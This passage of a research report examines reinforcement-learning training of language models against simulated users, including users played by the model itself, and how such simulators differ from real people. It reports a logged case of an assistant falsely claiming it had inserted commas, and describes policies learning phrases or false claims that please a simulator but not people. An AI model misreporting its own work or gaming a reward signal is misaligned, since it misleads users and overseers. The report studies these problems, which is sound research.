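# Risks of training a model against simulated users that it plays itself

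## How a model is trained against users it plays itself

A user simulator is a program that writes the human side of a conversation. Developers of chat assistants, booking agents and recommender systems use simulators to train language models by trial and error. The model talks to the simulator thousands of times, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards behaviour that scored well. In older work the simulator was a separate program. Now it is usually another language model instructed to act as a customer, and sometimes it is the model being trained, which writes both sides of the conversation. A user played by the model being trained is a self-played user.

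A model that practises on users it plays itself may become good at serving users like itself rather than real people. Whether that happens, and how badly, depends on three details that the term "self-play" often leaves unclear: whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) produce the user's lines, which side of the conversation the training changes, and where the score comes from.

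### One booking, from hidden goal to update

In a hotel-booking task, for example, the developer's software puts a goal into the simulator's prompt before the conversation starts: two nights in Lisbon in May, at most €120 a night, a quiet room and free cancellation. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, receives only the opening message, a request for a hotel in Lisbon in May. It may ask about budget or noise, and the simulator answers from its goal. It may also search a catalogue or propose a room. The two sides alternate until the simulator accepts a room and emits an end marker, or until the conversation reaches a turn limit. Each complete conversation is a rollout, and at its end the policy receives a reward, the number that training is meant to raise.

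In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) put the user's intent in the prompts of both the simulator and the judge model that scores the finished conversation, while the assistant has to work it out from what the user says. They argue that this is realistic because people seldom say everything they want at the start. It is less settled how much the simulator should know. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), the simulator's prompt can include the reference answer, along with an instruction to release information gradually. In *SimRec*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a shopping recommender and give the simulator only a description of the need, not the target product, because they say a simulator that has the answer leaks it into the dialogue.

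The reward can come from a program that checks the booking against the goal, a judge model that grades the transcript, or the simulated user, which rates the assistant turn by turn. Suh and colleagues use two judges and average their scores, each from 0 to 10. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests ratings from the simulated user, but with two different models, a Gemma model as the user and a Qwen model as the assistant. If the policy played the user itself, it would be rating its own responses.

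Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning. The version that matters most here is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which runs the same task several times and scores the attempts against each other. In TravelGym, for example, a travel-booking environment that Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built for *UserRL*, the model earns 0.2 for a question that brings out a preference and 0.2 for a successful search. It earns 1.0 for choosing the best option, 0.8 for an acceptable one, and nothing for a wrong one.

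Suppose the policy attempts the Lisbon task four times. In the first rollout it asks two good questions, searches, and picks the best hotel, for a total score of 1.6. In the second it asks one question and picks an acceptable hotel, scoring 1.2. In the third it asks nothing and picks an acceptable hotel by luck, scoring 1.0. In the fourth it asks nothing and picks a wrong hotel, scoring 0.2. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.51. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation to get each rollout's advantage, here about +1.18, +0.39, 0 and −1.57. The update makes every token (word or word fragment) that the policy wrote in the first two rollouts a little more likely, and every token it wrote in the fourth a little less likely. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change the policy. Many implementations also penalize the policy for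 drifting from the original model. Zhang and colleagues keep a small penalty, and Qian and colleagues drop it to encourage exploration.

Real versions vary the scoring. The best setting in Qian and colleagues' experiments discounts later rewards, so the same booking counts for more when it takes fewer turns. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, this setting averaged 0.565 across their environments, compared with 0.508 for a plain sum of the rewards.

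GRPO compares each rollout only with other rollouts of the same task, so if they all score the same, the policy learns nothing from that task. GRPO also can't distinguish a rollout that scored higher because the policy asked a better question from one where the simulator happened to be forthcoming. That kind of luck averages out over many rollouts, but if a phrase reliably makes the simulator forthcoming, the update reinforces it whether or not it would work on a person.

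### The objective

Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, a report from Meta Superintelligence Labs, write the loop as a single objective. In slightly simplified symbols:

J(θ; φ) = E[ R(c, τ) ]

θ stands for the policy's weights and φ for the user simulator's. The task c includes the hidden goal, τ is a rollout, R is the reward, and E is the average over tasks and over the conversations that this policy and this simulated user might have. Training changes θ to raise J, which measures how well the policy does with that particular simulated user. A developer wants the policy to do well with real people, but the training loop does not measure that.

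Writing out the probability of a conversation shows how much the user contributes:

P(τ | c) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | Hₜ; θ) · u(xₜ₊₁ | c, Hₜ, yₜ; φ)

At turn t, the policy π reads the history Hₜ and writes a reply yₜ. The simulator u, which also has the task c, then writes the next message xₜ₊₁, so half of the factors in the conversation's probability come from the simulated user. Suh and colleagues call the user the environment's "transition function", the reinforcement learning term for what determines the next situation, so a policy gets no practice in situations that its simulator never produces.

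### Four ways to supply the user

| Arrangement | The user's weights | What happens to the user during training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frozen model | φ comes from another model and stays fixed | Nothing |
| Frozen copy of the policy | φ = θ₀, the policy's weights at the start | Nothing, while the policy moves away from it |
| Refreshed copy | φ = θ as of the last refresh | It follows the policy with a lag |
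| Live shared weights | φ = θ at every step | It changes with every update |

The simulated user is usually a separate frozen model, and most of the experimental evidence comes from this set-up. By the definition above, such a user is not self-played, though how similar the two models are varies a good deal. Qian and colleagues train Qwen3 policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters against Qwen3-32B, which belongs to the same family but has different weights. They chose that user because GPT-4o would have cost too much. They train the policy in five environments, with eight rollouts per task and up to sixteen turns in each, and test it in those five and three new ones. Before this training, the policy learns to imitate about a thousand high-scoring conversations in which GPT-4o wrote both sides. So even a set-up with a separate user can start from conversations that one model had with itself,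 though that model is not the one being trained.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) uses two less closely related models, with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the user. The tasks are document writing, coding and mathematics. To reward a candidate reply, the method simulates several ways the conversation could continue over the next few turns and averages their scores. Each score combines success at the task with a judge's rating of how engaging the exchange was, minus a penalty for length. The policy then learns by PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a second network to estimate expected reward, or by DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In a study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%, so training with a simulated user from a different developer can improve results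 with real users.

A frozen copy would be simple to build by saving the policy's starting weights and prompting them to act as the customer. The policy would then train against an exact copy of itself at first and an outdated one later. None of the systems in this section uses a frozen copy in pure form, and none uses a refreshed copy, where the current policy replaces the user after a set number of updates. The closest is *EAU* (2026), where the user adapts to the policy during training but is never the policy itself. A supervising "meta-agent" rewrites the rules that govern the user's answers, adjusts how often a language model answers in place of the rules, and tunes that model's randomness and persona.

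### One set of weights on both sides

When the simulated user runs on the same weights that are being trained, both kinds of factor in the formula depend on θ, and the developer has to decide how to handle the user's factors.

The cautious option is to mask the user's tokens. They stay in the policy's context, so its replies still depend on them, but the algorithm leaves them out of the loss it uses to compute its update. Masking is routine when the user is a separate model. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), which uses a frozen DeepSeek model as the user, masks the user's words even in the preliminary stage where the agent only imitates transcripts.

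With shared weights, though, the simulated user can still change even when its tokens are masked out of the loss. Suppose an update on the assistant's tokens makes the model terser and more likely to favour hotels in the old town. The next batch of rollouts uses the same updated weights for the user, so the customer may well become terser too, and easier to please with a room in the old town. The full gradient of J(θ; θ) has one part for how the weights change the assistant and another for how they change the user. Masking removes the second part, so no term in the loss pushes the user's changes towards or away from the behaviour of real people.

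The other option is to train on the user's tokens as well, and the result then depends on how the user is rewarded. In Zhang and colleagues' self-play version, one Qwen3-4B model plays shopper and recommender, and training optimises both roles for the success of the recommendation. This gives the shopper an incentive to be easy to serve, which can lead the two roles to adapt to each other, an effect seen more plainly in cooperative games. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids that particular incentive. Its single model plays every participant in a negotiation or a party game, and in the negotiations a judge scores each participant separately, partly on its own goal. These tasks differ from serving a customer, but they are a clear example of training in which both sides share weights and both are rewarded.

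It also required a different algorithm. GRPO compares separate attempts at one task, but here the parallel outputs come from participants in the same conversation, who influence each other and jointly determine the outcome. The group average then has no clear meaning, so Jiang and colleagues went back to PPO. Even then, a poor turn received credit whenever its conversation happened to end well. Their small models would repeat the game's instructions or mix languages, and training "fails easily" without precautions that included a separate GPT-5 filter on each turn.

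Zhang and colleagues compared three treatments of the simulated user's tokens, all after 500 training steps. They measured NDCG@100, a score out of 100 for how near the top of its search results the recommender places the right product. Masking the user's tokens gave 20.57, training on them with the reward explicitly shared gave 20.97, and training on them without explicit sharing gave 21.75. These differences of around a point or less are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the scores don't measure whether the simulated user stayed realistic. Its feedback was shorter under self-play, with a median of 114 characters compared with 195 for the untrained model.

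Their comparison of self-play with an outside user is more informative, though hard to interpret. The outside user was Qwen3.6-Plus, a larger relative of the policy. On the ESCI shopping dataset, self-play nearly matched it, scoring 34.72 against 35.42 with the outside user. On Amazon C4, another shopping dataset, self-play scored 19.77, well below both the 24.72 with the outside user and the model's 22.94 before any training. With a simpler keyword search engine, self-play scored higher than the outside user on ESCI. The researchers warn that the two users differ in size and stability as well as in whether they share the policy's weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights.

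Some developers use a separate model for each role because a single model that plays several can mix them up. *Interplay* (2026) trains a user model and a recommender model on the same dialogues, each learning only from its own lines, partly to prevent this.

### Why developers simulate users

Developers simulate users mainly because training takes so many conversations. Qian and colleagues draw 128 tasks for each training step and run eight rollouts of each, for a total of 1,024 conversations per step. Zhang and colleagues logged 31,808 shopping sessions. Wu and colleagues call sampling such conversations from human participants "costly and impractical", and Phan and colleagues add that human conversations are hard to reproduce. A volunteer could not replay one request eight times without remembering the earlier attempts. Suh and colleagues also cite safety, since a simulator spares people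 from dealing with a half-trained model. When the model plays the user itself, there is also no second model to host or pay for.

The groups that report doing this include Salesforce, Microsoft, Meta and many universities. Their research reports describe ordinary practice in the field, but they do not show how any particular commercial assistant was made. According to Phan and colleagues, most frameworks for training agents prompt an off-the-shelf assistant model to play the user. A simulator made this way has not been trained in how users behave. Phan and colleagues and Suh and colleagues also build learned simulators, by further training a model on what real users wrote.

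### Earlier work

Simulated users are older than language models. Researchers in spoken dialogue used simulated callers when they first applied reinforcement learning to telephone systems, because a learning system needed far more calls than people would make. A common design was the agenda-based simulator, which kept a list of things the caller still had to say and worked through it by rule. These simulators were crude, but they were clearly distinct from the system they trained. Ni, Wang and colleagues note in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (2026) that simulators for recommender systems used to need large amounts of user data and worked for only one form of recommendation. Language models removed most of that work, since a paragraph of instructions can now produce a passable user for almost any task.

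Researchers borrowed dialogue self-play from games. After programs mastered Go by playing against themselves, researchers tried the same method with negotiation in 2017. In *Recommendation as a Communication Game* (2019), one bot sought a recommendation and another, the expert, gave it. Only the expert learned from the reward, which favoured early recommendations. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Simia, a system in which one language model plays the user, the agent and the software around them. This lets it produce more than 90,000 training examples without a real environment.

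### What a self-played user has in common with the policy

Self-play with simulated users differs from self-play in Go, where a copy of the program is a valid opponent because the rules decide who has won. Much recent self-play with language models also has results that can be checked. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists systems in which a model plants a bug in a program and then has to fix it, or sets itself tasks with checkable answers. In a conversation with a simulated customer, a program may be able to check the booking, but it has no rule for checking whether the customer behaved like a real one. A copy of the model is a valid customer only so far as it resembles people.

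A self-played user resembles the policy much more closely than a real user does. The goal is hidden from the policy only because the policy's prompt leaves it out, and the goal never covers everything. If the policy asks whether a hotel guest wants a high floor and the goal doesn't specify, the simulator may improvise, which *EAU* lists among the faults of language models as users. The same weights produce both the question and the improvised answer, so the answer is likely to be the one the policy would have guessed. This makes guessing look like a better strategy than it is with real users, whose tastes the policy does not share.

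The same is true of style. Suh and colleagues point out that role-playing simulators write predictable messages, so the policy practises in only a narrow range of situations. Their simulators and assistants were all Qwen2.5 models, but with different weights. When the weights are identical, the simulated user's messages have the policy's own phrasing, including its habits of politeness and order, and a question that is clear to the policy will probably be clear to the simulated user.

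Mistakes that the policy and the simulated user share may matter most. Suppose the policy wrongly tells the Lisbon guest that the price includes the city tax. Someone who has paid that tax before would object. A simulated user with the same weights probably has the same false belief and accepts the booking. Unless the reward check covers taxes, the update then makes the policy more likely to repeat the false claim. A user played by another developer's model might catch the error. Whether a model from the same family would catch it depends on how much training it shares with the policy.

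## How simulated users differ from real ones, and why

Researchers have measured how closely simulated users resemble people by giving both the same tasks. Several of these comparisons use τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Each task has a written instruction for the customer, which might ask them to return an air purifier and supply a name and postcode. The agent isn't shown this instruction, but has a database of orders or flights, tools for changing the database, and a company policy to follow. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced, and scores the agent 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A language model normally plays the customer, but a person can work from the same instruction and type the customer's messages instead, with everything else unchanged.

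Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real and simulated users on the same 165 tasks. They recruited 451 adults in the United States and collected three human conversations per task with an agent running on GPT-5.2. They then ran the same agent with 31 simulators. Several of these were other OpenAI models, but none was GPT-5.2, so the study did not test a model playing its own user.

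### What people do that simulated customers don't

Zhou and colleagues sort the customer's behaviour into four dimensions. Communication style covers length, politeness and punctuation. Information pattern is how much the customer gives away per turn, and how early. Clarification covers questions, hedging and expressions of certainty, and error reaction covers frustration, accusation and changes of plan. Software counts all of these with word lists and pattern matching. Some of the differences are large:

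| Share of the customer's turns that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a politeness marker such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

To turn each row into a score, they compare the model's value M with the human value H:

Dice = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

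Equal values give 100. GPT-4o's politeness gives about 48, and its very short turns give about 7. The average over the measures in a dimension is that dimension's score, written D1 to D4. The User-Sim Index then combines six numbers:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 · (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rate with the simulator differs from its success rate with people. It is the average absolute difference across five bands of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of a conversation match those of the people who took part.

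Zhou and colleagues scored people against other people and got an index of 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Communication style was the weakest dimension for most models, and no simulator scored above 60.8 on it, while people scored 87.4. Information pattern was the strongest, with a best score of 88.9, compared with 97.9 for people. This is a little surprising, because the usual complaint about simulated users is that they give all their information at once.

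In the transcript of the air-purifier task, a human customer typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, got an authentication error, typed a username, and later answered "I am not sure" to a question about the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, thanked the agent and finished in three turns, compared with the human's eight. In an airline task where the agent pulled up the wrong reservation, the person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right one, and suggested something else the agent could do in the meantime. The error-reaction counts are the least reliable part of the index, because the software searches every turn for frustrated or accusatory wording without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

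These habits change how often the agent succeeds. GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. By this measure, most assistant models are easier users than real people. The exceptions were the four simulators that their developers had fine-tuned to imitate people, with which the agent succeeded less often than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following long role-play instructions rather than to realism, and those models' low index scores support this explanation.

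The people in the study were also playing a role, since they were paid to follow written instructions, such as to return an air purifier. They were probably more patient and better prepared than customers with a broken appliance. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which the participant seemed to make too little effort. In a calibration sample, it rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a human checker had accepted. Using paid participants and filtering their conversations may both have excluded some of the vaguer and more irritable customers. If so, the sim-to-real gap, the difference between simulated and real users, is wider than Zhou and colleagues measured.

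Simulated users also rate agents more leniently than real users do, which matters when the user supplies the reward. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and overall quality by 18%, though it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had finished the task. The automatic check often disagreed with people too. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored 0 to be successes, and 33% of those it scored 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The success rates above use this check for both real and simulated users, so they can be compared, but they are a poor measure of whether customers got what they wanted.

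### Whom simulated users represent worst

An average over people hides large differences between them. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of the retail tasks to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted four of them with a GPT-4o agent. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, in three age bands. Most groups had about 40 people.

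The agent succeeded in 50.6% of attempts by speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of attempts by speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap grew with age, and among people aged 55 and over the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 participants. The difference between dialects remained statistically significant after controlling for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant.

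Simulated users also predicted outcomes less accurately for the worst-served group. The calibration error, here on a scale of 0 to 100, was 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English. Among the younger participants, the error was 18.9 for both Indian English speakers and speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer could try to correct an agent that fails more often with one dialect, but if the simulated customer never writes in that dialect, the fault does not show up in the rollouts and training does not address it.

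### Coding, writing and search

Customer service is a narrow setting, with a fixed goal and a right answer. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users who had asked a chatbot for help with code or writing. The researchers sampled 5,000 logged conversations and gave each simulator the goal of each real user. A language model then described the user's behavior in every conversation, real or simulated, under six headings, such as how they made requests and how they responded to the assistant. The researchers converted these descriptions to vectors and grouped them into 500 clusters, each representing one way of behaving.

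If P(c) is the share of real conversations in cluster c and Q(c) the share of simulated ones, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(c) log [P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log [Q(c) / M(c)], where M = (P + Q) / 2

Mehri and colleagues' measure of the difference between real and simulated users is zero when both are distributed over the clusters of behavior in the same way. It rises when a simulator leaves out things that people do or does things that people rarely do. As a baseline, they compared real users with other real users who had similar goals, and got 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator on coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246, nearly nine times the baseline. On writing it scored 0.466. UserLM-8b, a purpose-built simulator, did better on writing with 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

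The simulators were fairly close to people in what they asked for and the background they gave, but much less so in tone and in their mix of conversational moves, such as informing, requesting or agreeing. Most of them also behaved much like each other, so replacing a self-played user with another company's assistant model may add less variety than expected.

Real people searching for information also write more briefly than the models that imitate them. In *AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026), a language model playing a search user wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8 and left out much that the earlier conversation supplied. The simulated user's queries also found a relevant passage on 57% of the turns where real users' queries found none. The system under test was a search engine rather than another language model, so this unrealistic success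 came from how the simulated user wrote and not from habits it shared with an assistant.

### One model on both sides

The most direct measurement of a model playing both user and assistant comes from Phan and colleagues, who kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on τ-bench and varied the customer. They report that the agent succeeded in 63.6% of interactions with real users, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. With GPT-5.5 on both sides, the success rate was therefore at least 18.8 points higher than with real users. Claude and Gemini come from different developers, but success rates with them fall within the same two-point range, so they seem to share whatever makes GPT-5.5 an easy customer for itself.

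The size of that gap is uncertain because Phan and colleagues may have reused Zhou and colleagues' baseline, in which case part of the gap reflects a better agent rather than an easier customer. The 63.6% figure is exactly what Zhou and colleagues obtained with a GPT-5.2 agent, and the human reference scores in the two papers also match. In Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, which used the same agent throughout, the largest gap was 14.2 points.

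In a second case, Seshadri and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent on all 115 retail tasks with different models playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it scored higher with two of the other models than with its own. Results varied least from run to run when GPT-4o played both roles. The researchers suggest that similarity between agent and user may make scores more stable, but three runs per pairing is weak evidence for that.

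They also graded the difficulty of the tasks by having GPT-4o play both user and assistant five times on each one, then picked three tasks at every level from no successes to five. With American participants, GPT-4o succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed with itself, but in only 39.0% of attempts at the tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five. Chance explains some of the first result, because if GPT-4o failed a task five times partly through bad luck, it will tend to do better on a retry. Chance explains the second result less easily, because GPT-4o's average success rate on retail tasks was about 68% when it played both parts, so luck alone should have raised the rate on those tasks from 60%, not lowered it to 39%.

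In the coding and writing study, Qwen3.5-122B was the assistant in every conversation and also one of the simulated users. As a simulated user, it ranked eleventh of 24 on both tasks.

In all three cases, a model paired with itself looks much like any other assistant model playing a user. This suggests that most of the gap between simulated and real users exists before training begins and has little to do with shared weights. But these measurements would miss false beliefs that both copies share. If the simulated customer accepts a wrong price because it shares the assistant's mistake, the behaviour counts look normal, and τ-bench's database check may pass too. The weights also stayed fixed throughout, so the results describe a self-played user at the start of training and don't show what happens as the policy changes.

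### Assistant bias

Models from different companies play users in similar ways, which suggests that the cause lies in how companies make them. Developers train chat models to give complete, clear and cooperative responses. A simulator prompt then asks the same model to play a customer who may leave out details, write unclearly or be uncooperative. Assistant bias is the model's tendency to stay helpful, clear, polite and focused on the goal while playing a user.

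*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports that assistant models make poor simulated users, and that better assistants make worse ones. Their habits as assistants don't match how real users behave. Real users rarely perfect a request. They word it in their own way, sometimes with only partial effort, and refine it as they go. The researchers then trained a simulator, UserLM, to write the human side of conversations. With UserLM as the user, GPT-4o's performance on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.

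A simulated user can lower the score by muddling the task, so a lower score does not prove that the user was more realistic. UserLM-8b did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, with an index of 62.0. It gave 4.8 names, numbers and other identifiers per turn, compared with 2.6 for people, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. But that study required simulators to follow complex role-play instructions, which suits assistant models. On Mehri and colleagues' open-ended writing tasks, UserLM came closer to people than any other simulator, though the overlap with its training data may have helped.

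Comparing one model before and after assistant training is a better test of whether that training is the cause. Mehri and colleagues did this in a preliminary experiment on writing. The base version of Qwen3.5-4B, which had been trained to continue text but not yet to be an assistant, behaved more like real users than the finished version did on all three of their measures. The experiment covered only one small model and one type of task, but the result fits the explanation well.

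Assistant bias can also make simulated users more demanding than real ones. Phan and colleagues describe a logged conversation in which an assistant told an English learner that it had inserted missing commas, but it hadn't. The real learner thanked it and moved on. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were asked to write the learner's next message, all three pointed out the inconsistency. A policy trained against such users would get corrections that many real people would never give it. The assistant in the log was a different model, so the example doesn't show whether these three would have caught an error of their own.

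### Finding the user role inside a model

In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for assistant bias in a model's internal activity. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Certain directions in the space of activations correspond to traits, and adding one of these directions to the activations while the model writes can strengthen the trait. The researchers looked for a direction that corresponded to being the user.

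They took 720 logged conversations, 30 from each of 24 categories. Qwen 3.5 9B read every conversation and wrote two reflections on it, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's. A second model filtered out reflections that did not fit the role. The researchers then recorded the activation at the first token of each reflection and averaged the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ [h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)]

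Here h(d, user) is the activation for conversation d in the user's role, and N is the number of conversations. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so its topic and wording largely cancel out in the subtraction, and what remains is mostly the difference in role. To steer the model, they added the direction back to each activation h, scaled to its length:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

With α = 0 the model is unchanged. The researchers stopped at 0.3, because stronger steering made the output worse.

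Steering had a strong effect on style. The researchers asked the model to write a request for help with a given goal, without telling it to act as a user, and a judge model scored the request from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and gradual release of information. The unsteered average was 1.51. Steering towards the user at layer 11 with α = 0.3 raised it to 3.76, higher than the researchers got by prompting the model to write like a user. Steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. When the goal was to assemble flat-pack furniture, the version steered towards the user just asked for guidance through the process. The version steered towards the assistant set out the whole procedure in its request, from checking the parts against the diagram to tightening the fasteners at the end, which was most of what the assistant was meant to provide.

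Jeong and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict when users give up. They showed it real eight-turn conversations, one turn at a time, and asked whether the user would continue or leave. It predicted an early exit in 48.4% of conversations without steering and 66.8% at α = 0.3. Its timing hardly improved. It picked the right turn in 4.4% of cases without steering, 5.9% at α = 0.2, and 4.4% at α = 0.3. At α = 0.3, it also predicted that about 15% of users would leave after the first turn. All the real users had stayed for eight turns, so the higher rate of early exits suggests that steering made the model more impatient without making it more accurate.

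The same overshoot appeared when the model played a struggling mathematics student. For this the researchers used *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark built on 909 annotated conversations between people and language models about mathematics and document writing. They counted how many of the student's messages showed each kind of difficulty:

| Share of student messages showing | Real students | Model, unsteered | Model, α = 0.3 |
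|---|---|---|---|
| doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| a mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| a clarification question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

The unsteered model almost never misunderstood the tutor, and steering brought that rate close to the human one. But steering also raised doubt and mistakes far above the human rates and left the number of clarification questions at about twice the human figure. Steering along one direction makes the model more like users in general, partly by suppressing the details that distinguish individual users. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, similarity to that student fell from 3.49 to 3.20 out of 5 under the strongest steering.

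Jeong and colleagues also measured activations along this direction without steering the model. Conversations with activations further towards the user role resembled real ones more closely, with a correlation of 0.43, or 0.31 after controlling for message length. In conversations of 20 to 40 messages, this activation gradually weakened, so the role prompt seems to work best at the start. If the same happens to a self-played user, it will drift back towards the policy's default character in long rollouts, where having a partner that behaves differently matters most.

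Most of this evidence comes from a single model of modest size, and other models did much of the judging. The direction shows only that the model represents the two roles differently, and that the user's role points away from traits such as being accommodating and cooperative. It cannot show that assistant training caused this difference. The comparison of Qwen's base and finished versions is better evidence on that question, though it is small.

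### Better prompts and stronger models

A better prompt is the easiest remedy to try, but it had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to the 11% seen in real users. Uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer even though the prompt had asked for it. The overall index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

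Zerhoudi and colleagues ran a harder test, using a classifier trained to tell simulated messages from real ones. They scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 when the classifier can only guess and 1 when it separates the two perfectly. They tried a hand-written instruction to be terse, automatic, repeated revision of the prompt, and examples of real messages. None brought the AUC below 0.85. The terse instruction shortened the messages, but tests with the simulated user still overestimated how well the search engine served people. The gap closed only when they retrained the simulator's weights.

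Prompts can still make a simulator good enough for some purposes. In *SimulatorArena*, when simulators' prompts included a profile of the real user's background and message style, their ratings of assistants correlated with human ratings at about 0.7. A simulator can rank assistants in roughly the right order while rating them all too highly. GRPO scores rollouts against each other, so it would also cancel out any inflation that was the same for every rollout. But the differences described here vary, because simulated users are easier on some tasks and with some styles of conversation than others.

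Results up to early 2026 gave little support for the other hope, that stronger models will play people better. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 71.2 for GPT-4o and 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But scores fell in other families, from 66.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 59.2 for the later Claude Opus 4, and from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models weren't reliably better either. In the coding and writing study, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was closer to real users than the 70-billion-parameter one.

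Newer models look better on behaviour. Phan and colleagues report the index without its ratings component. If we remove the same component from Zhou and colleagues' scores, Claude rises from 56.4 for Opus 4 to 69.3 for Opus 5, and Gemini from 59.1 for 3.1 Pro to 73.1 for 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's models gain less, from 73.8 for GPT-5.1 to 76.7 for GPT-5.5. The two sets of scores used different agents, which affects how a customer behaves, but when Zhou and colleagues changed the agent, the full index moved by at most 4.4 points. The gains for Claude and Gemini are too large to be explained by the change of agent alone.

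Newer models sound more like real customers, but the outcomes of their conversations did not become more realistic. The calibration error rose in all three families, for instance from 0.139 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.208 for Claude Opus 5. The doubt about Phan and colleagues' human baseline applies here too, so the rise may be partly an artefact. On present evidence, newer models are still easier to serve than real customers.

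The ranking of simulators also depends on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest to real users on coding but among the weaker commercial models on τ-bench. A small fine-tuned simulator called humanlm-opinion nearly matched it on coding but came last of the 31 on τ-bench, with a score of 46.9. A developer who trains against a separate simulator can test several and pick the one that suits the task. In self-play, the policy is the only simulator, so the user's realism depends on how well the policy plays that role. If Naous and colleagues are right, making the policy a better assistant can also make it a worse simulated user.

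## How errors in the simulated user carry over to real conversations

If a simulated customer is a little too agreeable in one message, that error can affect the rest of the conversation. The policy's next reply depends on that message, and the customer's next message depends on the reply, so the conversation can develop in a way it never would with a real customer. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proves a limit on how far this can distort a policy's score.

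### A limit on the distortion

The theorem takes one policy, π, and compares the total reward it can expect with real users, J_real(π), with the total it can expect with the simulator, J_sim(π):

|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) · δᵢ, with i running from 0 to H − 1

H is the number of turns, and R_max is the largest reward or penalty in a single turn. δᵢ is the simulator's error at turn i. It is the absolute difference between a real user's and the simulator's probability of sending a given next message, summed over all possible messages and averaged over the conversations that this policy has with real people. The error is 0 if the two always behave alike and 2 if they never send the same message. An error of 0.1 means that, on average, 5% of the simulator's probability would have to move to different messages to match a real user.

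The proof tracks how far real and simulated conversations have drifted apart. Let Δₜ be the same kind of distance, measured between the conversation histories that real users and the simulator have produced by turn t. The proof assumes that both start the same way, so Δ₀ = 0. In each turn, the simulator can add new drift of at most δₜ by answering differently from a person who has seen the same history. The old drift can't grow by itself, because the simulator treats identical histories identically wherever the two sets overlap. Therefore:

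Δₜ₊₁ ≤ Δₜ + δₜ

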